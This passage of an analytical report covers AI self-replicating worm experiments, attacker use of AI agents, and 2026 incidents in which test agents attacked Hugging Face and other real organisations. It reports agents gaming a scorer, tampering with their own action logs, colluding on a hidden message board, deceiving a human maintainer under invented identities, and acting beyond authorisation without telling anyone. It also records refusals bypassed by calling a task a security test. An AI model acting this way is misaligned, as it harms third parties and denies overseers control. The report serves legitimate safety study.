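The worm made up for this by trying again. If every attempt had an independent 37% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 60% after two attempts and 75% after three. In practice, some machines were much harder than others, and the spread slowed once most of the remaining machines were hard ones.

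On three more machines, the researchers planted flaws that became public only in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. They gave the worm public documents about these flaws, and it took control in 41 of 67 attempts. The worm didn't discover any of these flaws itself, but one like it could exploit a newly published flaw before many owners had repaired their machines.

The worm also sometimes rewrote its own code to get past security controls, although nobody had told it to modify itself. The researchers had put their containment outside the machines the worm could reach, and they checked its progress independently because it could have altered its own logs.

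The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Every machine had at least one planted flaw and could reach every other machine. None had antivirus software, an active firewall or anyone monitoring it. The researchers had written tools that did most of the routine work of copying the worm. In the main runs they also provided a shared pool of GPUs, so the copies never had to install the language model on a machine they had captured. When the researchers tested that step separately, it worked in 22 of 32 attempts. But they used a fairly modest model and deliberately left out features that would have made the worm harder to detect.

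Guan and colleagues argue that these limits don't affect their main finding that planning, copying and stolen computing power can together produce a worm that sustains itself. They have shown convincingly that these parts work together. But a worm lasts only if each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before somebody removes it. In this test nobody removed copies and vulnerable machines were everywhere, so we can't tell from it whether such a worm would grow or die out on a real network.

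Outsiders can't easily check the work yet, because the researchers have withheld details that might help criminals and plan to share the code only with people they have vetted. Live Science's *You can't patch your way out of it* noted that the paper hadn't been peer reviewed. It also quoted Tom Vazdar of the Open Institute of Technology as saying that "a camera becomes a thinking node in the attack network", which overstates what happened. A captured camera would extend the worm's reach, but the AI would still run on a machine with a GPU.

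### From 6% to 81%

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrower test at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley. The researchers told an agent to break into one named machine, install a language model there along with the software it needs to act as an agent, and get it running. A run counted as a success if the newly installed model answered a query.

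| Model | Released | Successful runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 | 33% |

These rates leave out runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, and counting its refusals as failures would lower its rate to 15%.

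Better hacking hardly contributed to the rise from 6% to 81% in nine months. Opus 4 had already taken over the target in all 36 of its runs, because the target was easy, but it copied the model's files in only eight runs and had a working copy in two. Opus 4.6 was far better at the installation, which is the sort of work that system administrators do every day.

"Self-replication" is also a loose description of these six results. Outsiders can't download Claude or GPT, so those models installed a copy of Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, instead of themselves. Some Qwen models did copy themselves. The most successful, Qwen3.6-27B, did so in 16 of 48 runs, again leaving out refusals.

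In a separate trial, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a rented machine in Canada. The model broke into a machine in the United States and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the Finnish copy to one in India. The researchers ended the chain after 2 hours and 41 minutes. This single trial doesn't show how often such a chain would succeed. In a similar test with two other Qwen models, only 3 of 48 runs produced a working copy.

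Real targets would again be harder to attack. Each test machine had one simple flaw and no defences, and stored login details where the agent could find them. The target also needed a GPU large enough for the model. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside a laboratory is probably finding such machines that are reachable and poorly protected.

Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity expert, compared the test environments to "soft jelly". According to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, he thought the results might look far less scary in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. That seems right, especially since copying a large model means transferring about 119 gigabytes. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, warned that we are rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. But these agents were following instructions, so the experiment is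 evidence of their ability, not their inclination. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* cites researchers who think a system's objectives, autonomy and access to tools matter far more than whether it can copy itself.

### TV boxes instead of data centres

A worm that needs a powerful GPU can run on few machines, so Anthropic's October study looked at whether language models could spread across cheap household devices. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that the researchers split one of Google's Gemma models, with 26 billion parameters, across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so an answer of 400 tokens, or roughly 300 words, would take about 17 minutes.

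In another test, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters set itself up on eight of nine types of hardware. The most complete test used eight simulated Android devices without password protection. GLM-5.2, an open model with 744 billion parameters, completed the whole cycle on all eight devices in four of five trials and on seven in the other.

However, GLM-5.2 was far too large to run on the devices. It stayed on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on them. According to Tom's Hardware, no other open model completed the sequence unless GLM-5.2 was directing it. The study therefore didn't demonstrate a model that could both spread by itself and run on TV boxes. Anthropic's forecast for the end of 2026 depends on small models catching up with GLM-5.2 by then.

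Volný's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech news report, describes copies that left notes for their successors. The small Qwen model set itself up successfully 45% of the time in the first generation, and between 61% and 84% of the time in later generations that could read the notes. Copies of an ordinary worm inherit only its code, but these also inherited experience, so they could improve without a random change to their code. They got better at setting up the model, but not at breaking into protected devices.

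The security expert Bruce Schneier told Scripps News (*AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*) that hackers have long hijacked household gadgets and that many can't be repaired once somebody finds a flaw. He thinks AI mainly adds "unprecedented speed and scale". The scale is plausible, but a worm that runs on TV boxes would be extremely slow.

### Days instead of minutes

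The Toronto worm took about five days to reach half of its small network, whereas Slammer probably reached half of 75,000 vulnerable machines in under three minutes. Slammer sent the same packet to every machine, while the Toronto worm's agent had to query its language model hundreds of times for each target.

The Toronto worm also spread at a roughly constant rate at first, about three machines a day, instead of doubling at regular intervals. One possible reason is that all the copies shared the same pool of GPUs. The growth equation that describes Code Red well doesn't fit this pattern, so we can't use it to predict how the worm would spread on a larger network.

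Palisade's agents took 30 to 60 minutes to make each copy, but they did so on machines with powerful GPUs and with the target already chosen. Volný reports that just getting a model running on weak hardware took 28 to 51 hours for a smaller model and 71 to 150 hours for a larger one. Anthropic expects the number of infections to take days to double.

Slow doubling can still produce a large botnet. Growing from one device to two million takes about 21 doublings. At one doubling every three days, that takes nine weeks, provided the growth never slows and nobody removes any copies. Administrators would probably notice signs of infection on a company's servers in that time, but hardly anyone checks a TV box for them.

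Such a botnet would have very little computing power for its size. Volný reports Anthropic's estimate that a network the size of Kimwolf could hold about 133,000 copies of a model, or one for every 15 devices. Together, the copies would have at most the power of about 40 H100s, a GPU common in data centres. The threat would come more from a botnet that is hard to remove and can slowly work out new attacks than from a superintelligence hidden on home devices.

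### How much damage experts expect

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) of GovAI, a nonprofit research centre, tried to estimate how much AI could add to the cost of worms that destroy or lock data, such as WannaCry and NotPetya. They surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people whose predictions have been unusually accurate) between July 2025 and January 2026. Each wave had only 17 to 21 respondents.

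The survey compared two scenarios for 2026. In one, AI stopped improving. In the other, a study at the end of 2025 had found that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, working alone for three months, develop an "elite exploit". This is an attack that spreads without anyone clicking on anything, gains high privileges and works against widely used software. In this scenario, anyone could download the AI, and it had no safeguards.

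In the second scenario, the median estimated chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage roughly tripled. The median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

These are conditional estimates, so they don't tell us how likely such a worm is. Suppose someone puts the chance at 5% without the new ability and 15% with it, and thinks there is a 20% chance that hackers will get it. Their overall estimate should be

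0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 5% = 7%

The median expert expected the condition to be met in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative, because the survey came before Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is much better at developing exploits. They don't think the condition had been met when they wrote, since nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards.

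The respondents had read an interim version of the report before answering, which may have moved their estimates closer to its conclusions. Halstead and Righetti advise treating the figures as rough orders of magnitude.

The survey also covered a different danger from the one in Toronto. Halstead and Righetti think elite exploits are the main bottleneck, because WannaCry and NotPetya both used ones that had leaked from the NSA. Guan and colleagues' worm used known flaws and careless settings, which they argue account for most real attacks. Both views can be right, because a worm needs an elite exploit to hit hospitals all over the world on the same day, but perhaps not to spread through badly maintained networks for weeks. If so, the survey's estimates miss part of the risk.

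### What attackers have done with agents

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a spying campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, says the group tried to get into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers told Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that they worked for a cybersecurity firm and were testing defences.

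Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself. People had to step in at only four to six critical decision points in each campaign, according to Guan and colleagues' summary of the company's report. The percentage measures how much of the work Claude did, not how much control it had. A manager who makes five decisions is still in charge even if an employee spends a month carrying them out.

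Anthropic later wrote that the important difference in this campaign was the software the attackers had built around the model, rather than their techniques. The software let the model connect the stages of an attack without waiting for a person. Testimony that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published in June describes a similar case, in which a suspected Chinese group used an agent with a memory system against Asian technology companies. The agent mapped its target and switched between tools based on its own reasoning.

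That group built partly on open-source tools, and attackers soon had another. In July 2026, a developer published ARTEX, a free program meant to help companies test their own security. It turns an operator's instructions into tasks for several AI agents and can use almost any language model. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had been using it since at least August, and that some had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that attackers preferred cheap Chinese models, partly because these complied without noticeable resistance when told the work was a security test.

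Attackers used ARTEX to steal personal information about some 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. The security company CrowdStrike had earlier said that a Chinese group used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*.

IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* explains that hackers targeting customers of a backup service tried to sign in to more than 2,250 organisations' systems. Some reports misstated this as the number of systems the hackers entered. An FBI official saw no apparent link between ARTEX and that month's outages, according to TRT Haber's *FBI*, a Turkish news report.

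Operators give the instructions, and the agents can handle most stages of an attack, from looking for a way in to taking the data, so people with little technical skill can run several attacks at once. The published accounts of the alert don't include a percentage for the work left to people.

#### Has anyone found a self-sustaining AI worm?

In October, Anthropic said it hadn't yet seen a complete rogue replicator, meaning an AI that keeps copying itself outside anyone's control. The November reports on ARTEX don't describe one either. The closest case is a campaign that Amazon observed through decoy systems between 3 October and 5 November. The campaign used ARTEX agents to steal keys to paid AI services, and used those keys to run the AI that searched for more. Amazon called this "a self-sustaining operation".

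The operation sustained itself only financially. The Vanguard USA and IBTimes UK don't mention it copying agents or models onto victims' machines, and the companies selling the AI services could cancel a stolen key. Amazon was only moderately confident that ARTEX was involved, and could not verify what the agents claimed to have achieved elsewhere. Still, an operation that pays for its own computing is a step towards Anthony Aguirre's scenario.

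### How much was left to people

These systems adapt their methods far better than any earlier worm or botnet. The Toronto worm planned a different attack for each machine. Some of Palisade's agents found that they could download the model from a public website instead of copying it from the first machine, although nobody had suggested this. But some of this adaptability came from people. The Toronto worm often abandoned a failing plan because its software forced it to, and the researchers had supplied much of the technical guidance.

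People also set the goals. Researchers told the Toronto worm to spread as widely as possible and told Palisade's agents to install a copy. The operators behind GTG-1002 and ARTEX chose whom to attack or what to steal.

It is less clear that people set the aim in an experiment described in SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*. Anthropic gave three Claude agents the job of moving a shared program to another programming language, but gave them conflicting goals. The agents ended up using self-replicating malware against each other. People had caused the conflict, but the agents chose to use malware, so agents given a harmless task can still carry out an attack.

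Many of the models raised some form of objection before they started. The largest Qwen model refused Palisade's task in 77 of 124 runs on the first target, often on the grounds that the access was unauthorised. These refusals are weak protection, because rewording the task as a contest or a safety test could get round them. GTG-1002's operators got round Claude's refusals in a similar way, by claiming to test defences.

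We know much less about what such agents do when somebody tries to stop them, because neither the Toronto network nor Palisade's had any defenders. The best clue is that the Toronto worm sometimes rewrote its code to try to get around a security control that had blocked it. But this doesn't show how it would respond to a person telling it to stop, and the worm had been instructed to spread.

None of these agents clearly carried on beyond its task. Palisade's last copy in India could have continued, but its prompt told it to do so. A task like "spread as widely as possible" is dangerous because it has no natural end. Conficker lasted for years without its operators, although it could only repeat old instructions. An abandoned worm that could plan new attacks would be much harder to outlast, even if all its attacks still served the aim its author had set.

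## AI agents that attacked real systems without being told to

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into organisations that nobody had told them to attack. People had asked all of them to break into computers as a test of their hacking ability, but the intended targets were practice machines. The largest break-in was at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

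### The Hugging Face break-in

Most of what we know comes from two reports. One is by OpenAI, which was running the agents. The other, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is by two researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Both reports rely heavily on the reasoning the models wrote out before they acted.

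#### Notes for other agents

In May, some agents that OpenAI was training were working on tasks it had accidentally made impossible, because they required files from websites the agents couldn't reach. On 12 May, one agent left a note in the service that agents used to install software, in case another agent had the file it needed: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found such notes and started leaving their own. OpenAI had never meant agents working on separate tasks to communicate.

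OpenAI had several chances to notice. One of its teams saw an agent using these notes in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to agents that were using the software service as a message board during a hacking test. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later the agents overloaded the service and it went down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

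The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent must use a known vulnerability in a program to retrieve a secret piece of data, the flag. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible, because not every vulnerability lets an attacker reach the flag. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's own trials.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Late on 8 July, one that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas. Other agents soon found the post. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", one wrote in its reasoning. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. METR found that by the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files.

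The impossible tasks contributed. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Time may explain part of this, because OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work.

#### Fooling a check that didn't exist

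Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the task. They didn't submit these flags immediately because their instructions said they would fail if they got a flag without doing the task. They had also read the research paper about ExploitGym, and they expected the scorer, the program that decides whether an agent has passed, to check the record of their actions and catch them. METR understands that OpenAI hadn't implemented this check, so the agents could have received full marks on the first night by submitting the flags.

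Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool it. They tried to swap the programs they were supposed to attack for easier ones, alter the records of their actions, and interfere with the scorer. One agent with an unusually large budget of computing time sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others.

Some experiments were likely to make the agent running them fail its own task, so "recruiters" looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent was reluctant to give up its remaining budget but apparently agreed after another told it that the result would save hundreds.

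#### The attack

The agents began to focus on Hugging Face because it might hold records of other runs, which could reveal how the scorer worked. The isolation meant to keep them off the internet had failed. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face login details publicly visible online and shared them on the board. Early the next morning the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose private information, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. By the afternoon they could run their own commands on the company's servers.

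About 700 agents took part. Among the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, more than 90% joined.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They also downloaded four private collections of code and some private data. In less than 13 hours, they went from access to one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. On the way, they took over a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud provider, and stored files in a stranger's account at a company that OpenAI doesn't name.

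At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. METR suspects that something outside the agents ended their runs, but doesn't know what. OpenAI didn't yet know about the attack, so it can't have ended the runs in response. Activity fell sharply, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

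OpenAI writes that the collective "successfully completed its objectives". The agents did get into Hugging Face, but most of them said they went there to find a way to fool the scorer, and METR found that by 13 July they still had no general way to do so.

#### Nine days to make the connection

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, agents took control of parts of OpenAI's research systems, some of them using keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. This set off an alert, and while investigating it on 20 July, OpenAI's staff found login details that Hugging Face had already cancelled because of the break-in. They realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same attackers.

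By then, nine days had passed since the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers, and ten weeks since the first note. OpenAI has since introduced monitoring that reads agents' reasoning, which it says would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Nobody outside the company has checked this claim, but it is plausible because the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing.

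#### Why the agents joined

METR had AI models sort through the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most agents gave more than one reason.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| To get shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| To look around in case something was useful | 44 |
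| Another agent had given them the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they were meant to attack | 25 |
| To help the other agents | 21 |

METR estimates that about 60% of the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30% mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI instead emphasizes that the agents tried to cheat by finding the solutions online. The two accounts overlap, since most agents gave both reasons and both are forms of reward hacking. METR's account fits the evidence slightly better, because many of these agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution to find.

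Many agents also recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another noted that attacking outside systems was beyond its task, then reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. METR looked for such awareness in a sample of only 10 to 30 records, so we don't know what share of the 700 had it. In that search, METR found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the test.

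One agent saw that another had probably uploaded malicious data to Hugging Face, called this malicious activity and declined to take part. A second kept using its stolen access but wouldn't restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, because it considered that too great an ethical risk. A third asked the board for permission to email a researcher and request access to private data. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the third agent accepted the veto.

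No agent told a human what was going on. METR found that only between three and six considered doing so. Some decided it wasn't their task, and others saw no way to report it but didn't look for one.

#### Whom they tried to deceive

Most of the agents' deception was aimed at the scorer. At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed intent to tamper with the records of their own actions, and about 7% did so on a small scale, making a record show a different command from the one the machine had run. The attempts METR found were obvious tests. The agents also often looked for ways around automated security checks at OpenAI and Hugging Face.

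The agents rarely tried to deceive people. In the clearest case of deception, an agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and labelled it as temporary network diagnostics. OpenAI also found little sign that agents were trying to mislead human reviewers.

#### How far to trust the investigation

METR's report is the best independent evidence about the break-in, but its investigators spent only six days at OpenAI. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from their report. They say that, apart from the removals they note, OpenAI took out nothing important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The investigators also admit that they considered how their report might affect companies' willingness to invite outsiders in again.

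The bigger problem is that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack. There were about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long. The model made mistakes, including missing a large amount of data for one draft chart, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. METR saw no sign that the model had lied but couldn't rule it out.

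About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model. That model wasn't available for experiments, so the investigators couldn't test whether it would behave the same way again.

The size of the message board and the order of events are fairly certain, because the messages survive and the investigators could trace most of them to the agents that wrote them. The figures for motives are much less certain, because an AI model labeled the motives and the investigators didn't have time to check its labels carefully.

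### Incidents at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests and reported its findings in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Around the same time, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, caught agents acting against real people during one of its tests, which it describes in its *Incident Report*.

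| System | Setting | Instruction given | What it did | Known harm | Who established it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic test, four runs | Find a flag in a simulated network, with no internet access | Broke into a real company that shared a name with the fictional target | Took login details and reached several hundred rows of a live database | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic test, one run | The same | Published a malicious software package | The package ran on 15 real systems, and Claude used a security company's login details to go further | Anthropic |
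| An unreleased Claude model | Anthropic test, one run | The same | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Unauthorised access | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI test, 10 of 122 runs | Solve a hacking challenge, with internet access | Took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations | None found | AISI |

#### Anthropic's open door

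In Anthropic's three incidents, the company told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the tests. Unlike the agents at OpenAI, Claude didn't have to break out of anything to reach the internet.

Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company it couldn't reach and found a real one with a matching web address. In all four runs, it eventually recognised in its reasoning that the company was real, but carried on.

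Mythos 5 had more trouble reaching its goal. It found that the fictional company's staff were supposed to install a software package that didn't exist, so it set out to publish a malicious one under that name. It needed an email address to open an account on the public website where programmers share such packages. It tried several ways of getting money to pay for a phone number for the email signup, and when these failed, it found a free email service that didn't require a number. The package was online for about an hour before the website's security systems removed it.

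Early on, Mythos 5 had written that if this was the real internet, publishing the package would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet wasn't real. It didn't recognise the organisations vouching for the security of its connections, and it took the machines' 2026 date as proof that the setting was staged, presumably because its training data ended earlier. When automated scanners started installing the package, it assumed they were part of the exercise.

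The third model also assumed at first that its targets were simulated. But it noticed that the machine it had broken into belonged to a cloud account with no connection to the test, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is reasonable for the third case and partly right for Mythos 5, although Anthropic concedes that how far the model went was less than ideal, whatever it believed.

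The argument is weakest for Opus 4.7. Anthropic says that when the model recognised a real system, it kept going because it assumed the system was part of the challenge. But by Anthropic's account, the model reasoned this way in only two of the four runs, and the company doesn't explain why the model continued in the other two.

Even where Claude was honestly mistaken, the mistake is worrying, because a model that will attack anything it believes to be simulated will also attack real systems that it mistakes for simulated ones. Anthropic's own prompt misled Claude by accident, much as GTG-1002's operators had misled it on purpose.

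Anthropic notes that the newest of the three models behaved best, but cautions that three incidents aren't a controlled comparison. The models faced different targets and found different clues. The third model's clue, a cloud account unrelated to the test, may have been harder to dismiss.

#### The British tests

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so they could download tools, and it turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. According to Out-Law, the institute hadn't explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do online.

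In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, a program whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one of them to approve the change. When somebody publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code.

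The agent also sent messages and files to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. In another of the 19 actions, which resembles the start of OpenAI's message board, an agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for using the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used the accounts.

Much of the deception at AISI was aimed at people, unlike at Hugging Face. One possible reason is that the agents at Hugging Face could mostly get what they needed from machines, while at AISI only a human maintainer could approve the change to the open-source project. If so, the difference reflects the obstacles the agents faced more than how honest the models were.

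Impossible tasks again seem to be part of the explanation. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the task. But AISI says this doesn't fully explain the behavior, because agents did the same in some runs where they had everything they needed.

AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the first of these actions, and stopped the runs within an hour. Anthropic found its three incidents, the earliest from April, only when it searched for them in late July. By the end of the month it had reached two of the companies involved, and neither had noticed the break-in.

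#### Were these publicity stunts?

Out-Law reported that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were stunts to show off the power of the developers' models. The companies could benefit from a reputation for dangerously capable models, and most of the details come from their own records.

It is very unlikely that the companies staged the attacks, though they may well choose flattering words to describe their models. Hugging Face reported the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and Hugging Face's own investigation found traces of OpenAI's systems. AISI has no model to sell. OpenAI also published facts that make it look careless, such as the decision to let the test continue after the alarm in June.

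### Did the agents know that their targets were real?

In several of these cases, people set up the test badly and the agents also behaved badly. Anthropic left Opus 4.7 connected to the internet by mistake, and the model carried on after recognising that its target was real. OpenAI gave its agents tasks that nobody could complete, and many of them then knowingly broke into another company. Comparing what the agents wrote about the target in their reasoning is therefore more useful than sorting the cases by whether people or agents were at fault.

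| Case | What the reasoning shows | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Many agents recognised that the company was real and outside their task | Almost all continued |
| Opus 4.7 | It recognised that the company was real in all four runs | It continued |
| Unreleased Claude model | It recognised late in the run that the target was real | It stopped |
| Mythos 5 at Anthropic | It considered the possibility and rejected it | It continued |
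| AISI | Mixed, and AISI is still analysing it | In the most serious case, the agent continued after a challenge |

The first two cases are the most worrying because better information wouldn't have stopped those agents, though tighter isolation might have. Mythos 5's behaviour at Anthropic looks more like a mistake about the facts, which an accurate description of the test might have prevented. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet at all if the instructions had been clear about which systems were off limits.

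AISI's case is hard to classify. The institute had given the agents real internet access, and it doesn't mention any false statement like the one in Anthropic's prompt, so it's harder to believe that the agent mistook the maintainer for part of a game. But most of the actions came from Mythos 5, the same model that had taken real security scanners for actors. AISI says it can't yet be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

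All of this depends on the agents' written reasoning being reliable, which it probably is, at least roughly, for the Hugging Face agents. They worked hard to falsify the records of their actions but made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning, which METR found odd because a scorer with full access could have read that too. Agents that don't expect anybody to read their reasoning have little reason to fake it. But the reasoning can leave things out, and an agent that never mentions that a company is real may still have treated it differently from a practice target.

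An AI agent that knowingly attacks a real target may still be pursuing a goal that people gave it. The agents at Hugging Face, for example, were trying to pass a test that people had set.

### Why the counts give no rate for ordinary use

Dividing the incidents by the number of runs gives very different answers.

| Test | Runs with an incident | All runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's review | 6 | 141,006 | 0.004%, or 1 in 23,500 |
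| AISI, all models | 10 | 122 | 8% |
| AISI, Mythos 5 only | 9 | 43 | 21% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol only | 1 | 35 | 3% |

AISI's overall share is almost 2,000 times Anthropic's. Differences between the models can't explain most of that gap, because both sets of tests included Mythos 5. The main reason is probably that AISI's agents had more opportunity. AISI gave all of them internet access and a hard problem, while Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have obtained access, including any in which it had no reason to try. Each figure therefore applies only to the tests that produced it.

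The Hugging Face numbers are even less suitable for calculating a rate, because the agents' decisions weren't independent. The 700 agents that joined the attack were reading the same messages, sharing the same tools and sometimes following each other's orders. If one agent hadn't posted those login details, the number that joined might have been close to zero. It is safer to count the break-in as one very large incident than to count each agent separately.

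The tests also differed from ordinary use in ways that make attacks more likely. The agents had instructions to hack something, and the developers' usual filters were off. At OpenAI, some agents could also work for days, with far more computing time than customers get. When OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that it gives customers, the models' tendency to break into outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some trials. This is good evidence that the setup matters a great deal, but the result is preliminary and comes from the company itself. The trials were also still hacking tests, so they don't show how agents behave when customers give them ordinary tasks, such as booking a flight.

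AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. That is mildly reassuring, but people found most of these incidents only by searching test records afterwards, so the counts could be too low even for the tests. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations, and neither of the two companies Anthropic reached had noticed. OpenAI's staff saw the message board in May and June but didn't recognise the danger.

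Even an accurate rate would soon be out of date, because OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have all changed how they run and monitor such tests, and each new model may behave differently. The incidents do show that agents can attack real systems without being told to, and that several agents continued when they had good reason to stop.

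## Whether the agents' aims were their own

Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that the company was outside their task, and almost all of them carried on. From this, one might argue that they had aims of their own:

1. The agents' conduct is easiest to predict if we assume that they were steering towards a certain outcome.
2. No person wanted that outcome.
3. The agents registered this and went on anyway.
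4. So they had aims of their own, which went against human wishes.

There are serious objections to each of the three premises. Even if all three are true, the conclusion depends on what "own" means, because an aim can be an agent's own in one sense but not another.

### Were the agents steering towards anything?

Someone who assumed that the agents wanted to pass ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking, could have predicted much of what they did. When one way of fooling the scorer failed, they tried another. They also found ways round problems that nobody had prepared them for. For example, an agent couldn't watch the scorer, because the agent's run ended when it submitted an answer. One agent realised that it could leave behind a small script that would send a message to the shared board when the scorer read the flag. After many failed attempts by other agents, one such script revealed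 the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

METR found that the agent that invented the trip-wire had also planned a more ambitious version. The agent put the risk that the script would spoil its submission at perhaps more than 20%, and the chance that the script would help at less than 5%. It deleted the script minutes before submitting.

The exact outcome the agents were steering towards is less clear. A trip-wire was no use to the agent that set it, because its run would be over before the message arrived. Some agents agreed to experiments that were almost certain to make them fail, and one accepted what another agent called "permadeath". Wanting the other agents to pass predicts this behaviour, but wanting to pass its own test doesn't, unless the agent had already given up on passing.

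Language models learn to continue text, and in *Role play with large language models*, Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds (2023) describe a chatbot as a model continuing a script in which one character is a helpful assistant. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and keeps it in mind until the end. A model will write that it has thought of one, but if you rerun its final answer several times, it may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers, because it never had a particular object in mind. Perhaps the agents in July likewise had no aim and were only continuing a story about a gang of hackers.

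Role-play can't be the whole explanation, because playing a role can require an agent to actually steer toward a goal. An actor playing a burglar on stage only has to look like one, but an agent playing a hacker on real servers has to find a way in. Shanahan and his co-authors warn that a model acting out a fear for its survival could do as much harm as a person who felt that fear.

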